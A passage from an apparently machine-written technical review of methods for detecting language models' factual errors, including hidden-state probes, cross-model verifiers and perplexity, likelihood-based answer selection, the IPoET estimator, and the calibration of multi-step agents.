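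To test this, the researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences from Wikidata, a public database. They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the distribution over next tokens changed. They classified a wrong answer as associated if this change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the answer evidently depended on information the model had learned about the name. They classified all other errors as unassociated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

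The researchers trained and tested separate probes for each kind of error, always against correct answers. The table gives the AUROC.

| Signal | Associated errors, Llama | Unassociated errors, Llama | Associated errors, Mistral | Unassociated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
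| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The last row strongly supports the recall reading. Page views contain no information about the model or its answer, yet they identified Llama's unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. Much of a probe's apparent ability to detect errors may come from detecting familiar names. Ferrando and colleagues found features for such names inside the network.

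Fine-tuning the model to decline had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined to answer 82% of new questions that lead to such errors, along with 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions that lead to those errors.

Some of the contrast between the two groups comes from how they are defined. Associated errors are those in which the name influences the answer at least as much as it does in a typical correct answer, so a signal that depends on this influence was bound to do badly. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention and point out that changing the hidden states of the name or the last token also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways.

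Even the AUROC of 0.69 is not clear evidence that a truth signal remains. All the associated errors lie above the average influence, while many correct answers lie below it. If half of the correct answers lie below it and the other half are influenced about as strongly as the errors, a probe that measured only the strength of the influence could reach 0.75 by giving lower scores to answers with unusually strong influence.

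Associated errors were also a minority, at 16% of Llama's errors. They were concentrated on well-known subjects, but even in the most viewed third of subject categories, they made up only 14 of every 48 errors.

Other researchers describe the internal signals differently. According to *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), models encode truthfulness in two ways, one anchored in the question and the other in the answer. The first is more common for popular subjects within the model's knowledge, and the second for obscure ones. If so, familiarity would determine where the signal is but need not be the signal itself. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model gave false answers to factual questions, retrieval activity continued but the links between groups of retrieval features were weaker. This suggests that false recall can look different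 from true recall, although the analysis did not separate associated errors from other errors.

Tan and colleagues' probes also detected many errors that models repeated in every sample, though less well than other errors. Repeated errors and associated errors probably overlap, but nobody has shown that they are the same.

*Not One Belief* (2026) warns more generally that a probe can learn the task from its labels instead of revealing what the activations represent. It also cites earlier work in which signals of truthfulness transferred poorly between datasets. Poor transfer counts against a universal truth signal, but it does not show that the signal is recall instead, since a probe that learned the format of its training questions would also transfer poorly.

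A useful experiment would train a probe only on unassociated errors and test it on associated ones. A probe that detects recall should do no better than guessing, while one that detects truth should keep most of its accuracy. The test would need correct and wrong answers about the same people, matched for how strongly the name influences the answer, because otherwise the probe could again succeed by measuring that influence.

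The opposite test would use correct answers that involve no recall. A researcher could invent a person, state her birthplace in the prompt and ask where she was born. The model would have to take the answer from the prompt, so a probe that detects recall should mark it as doubtful.

Some results count against the narrowest version of the recall reading. Kadavath and colleagues' predictor gave higher estimates when the prompt included a relevant document. When Sarfati and colleagues inserted misleading articles, their probe's estimates usually moved with the model's forecast. Both results would make sense if probes detected whether the model has a source for its answer, in its weights or in the prompt, even if that source is wrong. To distinguish this from detecting truth, researchers would need to give the model equally clear true and false documents about invented subjects and check whether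 the probe's estimates differ.

Cheang and colleagues recommend that future studies report results for associated and unassociated errors separately, because a single figure can hide the difference. If one probe had an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated errors, its overall AUROC on Llama's errors would be 0.89.

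## Does combining several models with activations work better?

A probe can miss an error if the model has learned a false association. Another model, trained on different text, may not have learned the same association. Tan and colleagues therefore also trained a probe on a second model's activations. The combination detects more errors, but much of the improvement may come from using a stronger model rather than a different one.

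### A probe on a second model

The cross-model probe adds another model, the verifier, to an ordinary correctness probe.

1. The answering model responds to a question. A probe on its hidden states produces an error score, s_A.
2. The verifier receives the question and the finished answer. It processes this text in a single pass and generates nothing.
3. A separate probe on the verifier's hidden states produces its own error score for the same answer, s_V.
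4. The final score is a weighted average of the two:

score = (1 − λ) × s_A + λ × s_V

If s_A is 0.2, s_V is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the final score is 0.5. With λ = 0.85, it is 0.71. Tan and colleagues tried 21 values of λ from 0 to 1 and kept the one that worked best on validation questions. Both probes learn from the same labels, which record whether the answering model was right.

The table gives the AUROC on self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample.

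| Answering model and test | Trained on same dataset, own probe | With verifier | Trained on other dataset, own probe | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.792 | 0.866 | 0.729 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.740 | 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 0.825 | 0.840 | 0.749 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.863 | 0.909 | 0.773 | 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SciQ | 0.747 | 0.812 | 0.743 | 0.793 |
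| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.851 | 0.933 | 0.787 | 0.875 |
| Mistral-12B, SciQ | 0.773 | 0.855 | 0.777 | 0.846 |
| Mistral-12B, TriviaQA | 0.816 | 0.850 | 0.693 | 0.787 |

The verifier raised the AUROC in all 16 comparisons, by 0.057 on average within a dataset and by 0.079 across datasets. On inconsistent errors the average gains were about half as large, partly because those scores were already close to 0.9. Even with a verifier, the AUROC was still 0.04 to 0.13 lower on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. Both datasets consist of questions with short factual answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a verifier would help when the format changes, which is when ordinary probes lose most of their accuracy.

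### A second viewpoint or a stronger model?

In every row of that table, the verifier was larger than the answering model. Qwen2.5-14B read the answers of the three smaller models, and Llama-3.1-70B read those of Qwen2.5-14B. The gains could therefore come from the verifier being a different model, from its greater knowledge, or from both.

Tan and colleagues also tested verifiers of different sizes on the same Qwen2.5-7B answers to SciQ questions. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors.

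| Verifier | Best λ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ is 1, so the final score comes entirely from an ordinary probe on a model ten times the size of the answering model. With Llama-3.1-70B, the verifier's probe alone provides 0.049 of the total gain of 0.054. For the large verifiers, then, nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing the original probe rather than combining it with another.

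The small verifiers are better evidence that a second viewpoint helps. Each was slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B's own probe, yet adding it improved the result. Llama-3.2-3B added more than Qwen2.5-3B did, and even slightly more than Qwen2.5-14B in the main experiment (0.845 compared with 0.840), so a verifier from another family may help for reasons other than size. But the differences are about 0.01, for one model on one dataset, without confidence intervals. Averaging two classifiers can also improve a ranking because some of their random errors cancel. A useful control would average two separately trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B.

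The 3B rows also count against the idea that a model's activations contain information about its own errors that another model's activations lack. A probe on a model half the size, which read the answer but didn't write it, did almost as well as a probe on the model that wrote it. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that models were only a little better at predicting their own success than another model's.

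The Llama-3.1-70B row may be flawed because the same model graded the answers to produce the training labels, so a probe on its hidden states could learn patterns in its grading. This is unlikely to matter much, since a manual review of 300 grades found one disagreement with a human. More importantly, the paper never compares the probe with the verifier's own answer to the question. Someone who can run a 72-billion-parameter model might do better to use its answer directly.

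### Checking an answer without labels

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, also have a verifier read a finished answer, but they use its token probabilities instead of its hidden states. This requires no training and no labelled answers. Their main score, cross-model perplexity (CMP), is

CMP = exp(−(1 / T) Σ_t ln p_V(y_t))

Here y_t is the t-th of the answer's T tokens, and p_V is the probability the verifier gives that token after reading the question and the preceding tokens. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, so CMP is high and the answer looks doubtful. A related score, cross-model entropy, measures how spread out the verifier's probabilities are at each token position, regardless of which token the answer has there.

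The table compares CMP with the answering model's perplexity on its own answer. Each model's accuracy is in brackets. The TriviaQA questions came without a supporting passage.

| Test | Answering model | Verifier | AUROC, own perplexity | AUROC, CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | OLMo-3-7B (56%) | Qwen2.5-7B (72%) | 0.599 | 0.896 |
| MMLU | Llama 1B (43%) | Qwen2.5-7B (72%) | 0.655 | 0.786 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 1B (42%) | Llama-3-8B (67%) | 0.851 | 0.938 |
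| TriviaQA | Llama 1B (42%) | Qwen2.5-7B (59%) | 0.851 | 0.738 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B (59%) | Llama-3-8B (67%) | 0.793 | 0.748 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B (54%) | Llama-3-8B (61%) | 0.542 | 0.704 |
| GSM8K | Llama 1B (37%) | Qwen2.5-7B (90%) | 0.531 | 0.652 |

On MMLU, CMP had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy. When an answer is a single letter, as on MMLU, CMP is the reciprocal of the probability the verifier assigns to that letter. The verifier is effectively answering the question itself, which may be why CMP works so well on MMLU. On trivia, adding a second model sometimes made the signal worse.

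Gorbett and Jana conclude that on MMLU a different architecture matters more than a stronger verifier, because CMP's AUROC had a correlation of only 0.11 with the difference in accuracy between the models. But with at most 15 pairs of models, even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. Models of the same size can also differ in ability. OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, for example, are about 15 points apart in accuracy on MMLU.

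The trivia results are evidence against diversity being the whole explanation. When Llama 1B answered, a larger Llama was a much better verifier than Qwen2.5-7B, which comes from another family but was less accurate on these questions. Models from the same family may also phrase answers similarly, so a related verifier would give fewer low probabilities just because of wording. Together with Tan and colleagues' verifier table, these results suggest that a verifier's knowledge usually matters more than its independence, although independence probably helps somewhat.

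A verifier also provides less information when it reads an answer than when it solves the problem itself. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B was right 90% of the time and Llama 1B 37%. If those figures come from the same problems, checking whether Qwen's final answer matches Llama's would predict whether Llama is right with an AUROC of at least 0.86, even in the worst case, where all of Qwen's errors fall on problems that Llama solved. CMP reached only 0.652. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that comparing answers gives a higher AUROC but takes 10 to 100 times as much compute per question.

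They also used CMP to decide which questions to pass from a weaker model to a stronger one. Their score is the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that the system closes, averaged as it passes on more questions. On MMLU, CMP scored 0.803 and the weaker model's own entropy scored 0.546. Random choices score 0.5 under the paper's formula, although the paper gives their score as zero, so the entropy was barely better than random and CMP was clearly better.

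### Choosing among several models' answers

Token probabilities from several models can also help a system choose an answer. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, had three models each answer a question and then had every model score every answer. An answer's score is its mean log-probability per token, averaged over the N models:

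score(Y) = (1 / N) Σ_i (1 / T) Σ_t ln p_i(y_t)

This score is the average of −ln CMP over all the models, including the one that wrote the answer. Suppose the three models give answer A mean log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.9 and −0.8, and answer B −0.4, −0.3 and −0.5. The model that wrote A is the most confident in its own answer, but B wins because its average is −0.4 and A's is −0.6. The score doesn't estimate the chance that an answer is right, so it isn't calibrated in the usual sense. The paper calls it calibrated because averaging puts the answers on a common scale.

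The system uses the score only when the answers have no clear majority. The paper's justification is that models are very unlikely to all give the same wrong answer, but Kim and colleagues' results contradict this. Scoring every question instead made little difference, partly because a score that rises with agreement will rarely overturn a majority.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy in percent. Each GSM8K row uses nine generated answers, and each ARC row uses three. "Random" means the system breaks ties at random.

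| Test and system | Random | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, nine answers from Qwen | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K, three answers from each model | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| GSM8K, three rounds of debate | 81.0 | 84.9 |
| ARC, three answers from Qwen | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| ARC, one answer from each model | 83.9 | 89.0 |

In Agrawal and colleagues' test on GSM8K, pooling nine answers from three models was 5.4 points worse than taking all nine from Qwen, the strongest of the three. They observe that systems of several models often do worse than one model's self-consistency. Replacing two-thirds of a strong model's answers with weaker models' answers can lower accuracy more than the added variety raises it. Likelihood-based selection overcame this problem on ARC and after debate.

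Two of the paper's other gains are less certain. With one answer per model on GSM8K, it reports that selection raised accuracy from 47.9% to 70%, which equals the maximum it lists for perfect selection. It also reports 71% when the score is applied to every question, which would exceed that maximum. On six MMLU subjects, the paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points, but the scores for the individual subjects give an average gain of 2.0 points.

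### Combining written reasoning with hidden features

A model's written reasoning can contain evidence about whether its answer is right, and training can make that evidence easier to detect. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, propose a method for this named IPoET (Iterative Policy-Estimator Training). It uses two models with the same architecture. The policy writes the reasoning and the answer, and the estimator reads them and predicts whether the answer is correct. The estimator computes its confidence from the final hidden state h of the last token:

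c = w · h + b, limited to values between 0 and 1

Training proceeds as follows.

1. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to give correct answers in the required format.
2. The researchers label a set of the policy's answers and train the estimator to minimize (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. They freeze the estimator and train the policy further. Besides a reward for a correct answer, the policy receives a penalty of (c − z)², so it learns to write reasoning from which the estimator can judge correctness more accurately.
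4. They freeze the policy, collect new answers from it and update the estimator on them.

For example, if the estimator gives 70% confidence to a wrong answer, the penalty is 0.49. If clearer reasoning leads it to lower its confidence to 20%, the penalty falls to 0.04, even though the answer is still wrong.

The researchers compared IPoET with an estimator trained only once and with a model trained with reinforcement learning to state calibrated confidence. In the table, the number before the slash is the AUROC on the kind of task used for training, and the number after it is the average AUROC on other tasks.

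| Training task and model | Trained stated confidence | Estimator only | IPoET |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.596 / 0.646 | 0.757 / 0.724 | 0.800 / 0.738 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.603 / 0.674 | 0.772 / 0.746 | 0.781 / 0.737 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 0.625 / 0.600 | 0.862 / 0.684 | 0.878 / 0.698 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.570 / 0.616 | 0.789 / 0.616 | 0.824 / 0.622 |

Most of the improvement over stated confidence comes from using an estimator at all, which added 0.16 to 0.24 on familiar tasks. Alternately training the policy and the estimator added another 0.01 to 0.04 on those tasks and changed results by −0.009 to +0.014 on others. A third round of training added almost nothing.

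Some earlier studies found that stated confidence worked better than a separate estimator. Xu and colleagues suggest that those estimators were trained for too long. In their own test, extra training kept reducing the estimator's error on the training data, but its Brier score on unfamiliar tasks worsened from 0.184 to 0.258.

They interpret the estimator's success as evidence that hidden states contain more information about correctness than appears in a model's output. The experiment only partly supports this, because the estimator is an entire second model whose weights all change during training. In practice, it is closer to a verifier of the same size, and it may learn to judge answers instead of finding a judgment already present in the policy's activations. A small probe on the unchanged policy would test the claim more directly, but the comparison doesn't include one.

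IPoET doubles the number of parameters a system has to store, but it took 500 seconds to answer and score 1,000 HotpotQA questions, compared with 555 for the model that wrote out its confidence analysis. Training took about 15 hours on eight graphics processors.

Xu and colleagues also measured the stated confidence of four smaller commercial models. On HotpotQA, the AUROC was 0.603 for GPT-5 mini, 0.671 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.537 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.509 for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.800 for IPoET. IPoET had an advantage because it had trained on HotpotQA questions. Each system also judged its own answers, so the systems had different errors to detect.

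### Tasks of many steps

A language model agent searches, uses tools and takes actions over many steps, so its user needs to know during the task whether it is likely to succeed. Lin and colleagues classified 120 papers by the source of the uncertainty, how researchers estimated it and when it arose during the task. Some sources, such as a faulty tool or an unclear request, are outside the model. Activations may show how a model responds to these, but they cannot fully reveal whether a tool's output is true. A second model that reads the same false output may make the same mistake as the first.

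Good calibration at every step also doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task. Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence in each of two steps, and each step is right 80% of the time. Both steps are right 64% of the time if their errors are independent, but 80% of the time if the errors always occur together. Multiplying the two confidences gives 64% in either case, which is too low when the errors occur together.

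In the paper's experiments, agents stated at every step how likely they were to eventually succeed. Lin and colleagues compared these forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. Runs had a limit of six steps in HotpotQA and 50 in ALFWorld, a simulated household.

| Model and task | Success rate | AUROC, stated forecast | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.591 | 0.562 |
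| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The step number helped predict success in ALFWorld because successful runs finished early, while failing runs often continued to the step limit. Llama's forecasts ranked runs worse than guessing would, and were higher on average in runs that failed. Its forecasts in the last ten steps exceeded the actual success rate by 83 percentage points.

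Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often (71.7%) than Qwen2.5-32B on the same HotpotQA questions, but its calibration error was higher (0.248 compared with 0.125). Its forecasts still ranked runs better than the step number did, though the step number carried almost no information because the runs averaged only 2.7 steps.

A warning must also come early enough to be useful. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. At that step, both models stated more than 84% confidence in their action on average. The agents later recovered the lost progress in about 60% of these runs but completed the task in at most 10%, because recovering had used up too many steps.

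These experiments tested stated confidence, not probes or comparisons between models, but they show what either method would need to achieve. Sampling an agent five times at each of 50 steps would take 250 generations. Repeating the whole task may be impossible if the agent has already sent a message or deleted a file. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend signals that take little compute, including hidden-state probes, for monitoring an agent while it works. A verifier that reads each step would need 50 passes, but each pass would also have to process the growing record of earlier steps.

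### Access and cost

Which method to use often depends on what a user can access. In the table, a reading means one pass through a finished answer without generating text. The sample numbers are typical of the experiments, not fixed requirements.

| Method | Access needed | Labelled answers for training | Extra work per question | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | text | none | a few words or a short analysis | none |
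| Self-consistency or semantic entropy | text | none | about ten answers | no second answering model |
| Disagreement between models | text | none | about ten answers, divided among the models | yes, preferably of similar strength |
| Review or debate | text | none | about five or more calls | optional, since copies can take part |
| Cross-model perplexity | verifier's token probabilities | none | one reading | yes, preferably at least as accurate |
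| Likelihood-based selection | every model's token probabilities | none | with three models, three answers and nine readings | yes, preferably of similar strength |
| Probe | answering model's hidden states | usually a few hundred or more | almost none | none |
| Cross-model probe | both models' hidden states | usually a few hundred or more | one reading | yes, and larger ones helped most |
| IPoET | weights of both models, for training | a large training set | one reading | yes, of the same size |

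Methods that need no labels for training still need some to turn scores into probabilities.

A model can read an answer faster than it can generate one because it processes all the tokens at once when reading. But arithmetic per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a 72-billion-parameter verifier does about ten times as much arithmetic to read an answer as a 7-billion-parameter model did to write it. At 16 bits per parameter, the verifier's weights also take up about 144 gigabytes of memory, compared with 14 for the smaller model.

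No study covered here compares all of these methods on the same questions. The closest comparison is Tan and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-7B on self-consistent errors in SciQ. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.478 and P(True) 0.616, while a probe on Qwen's own activations had 0.825 and the best cross-model probe 0.879. The test didn't include disagreement between the two models' answers, the most obvious alternative for someone who has a second model but no labels.

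The experiments that combined several models with activations or token probabilities used open models of at most 14 billion parameters to answer the questions. The tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the four smaller commercial models measured only stated confidence, so they don't show how well a cross-model probe would work on those models.

Such a test might not require access to a commercial model's activations, because when λ is 1, the cross-model probe needs only the text of the answer and the hidden states of an open verifier. But the verifier would often be weaker than the model it was checking, and most of the gains above came from stronger verifiers. The closest evidence on weaker verifiers comes from probes on 3-billion-parameter models, which had an AUROC of 0.813 on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, on science questions similar to those in the probes' training data.
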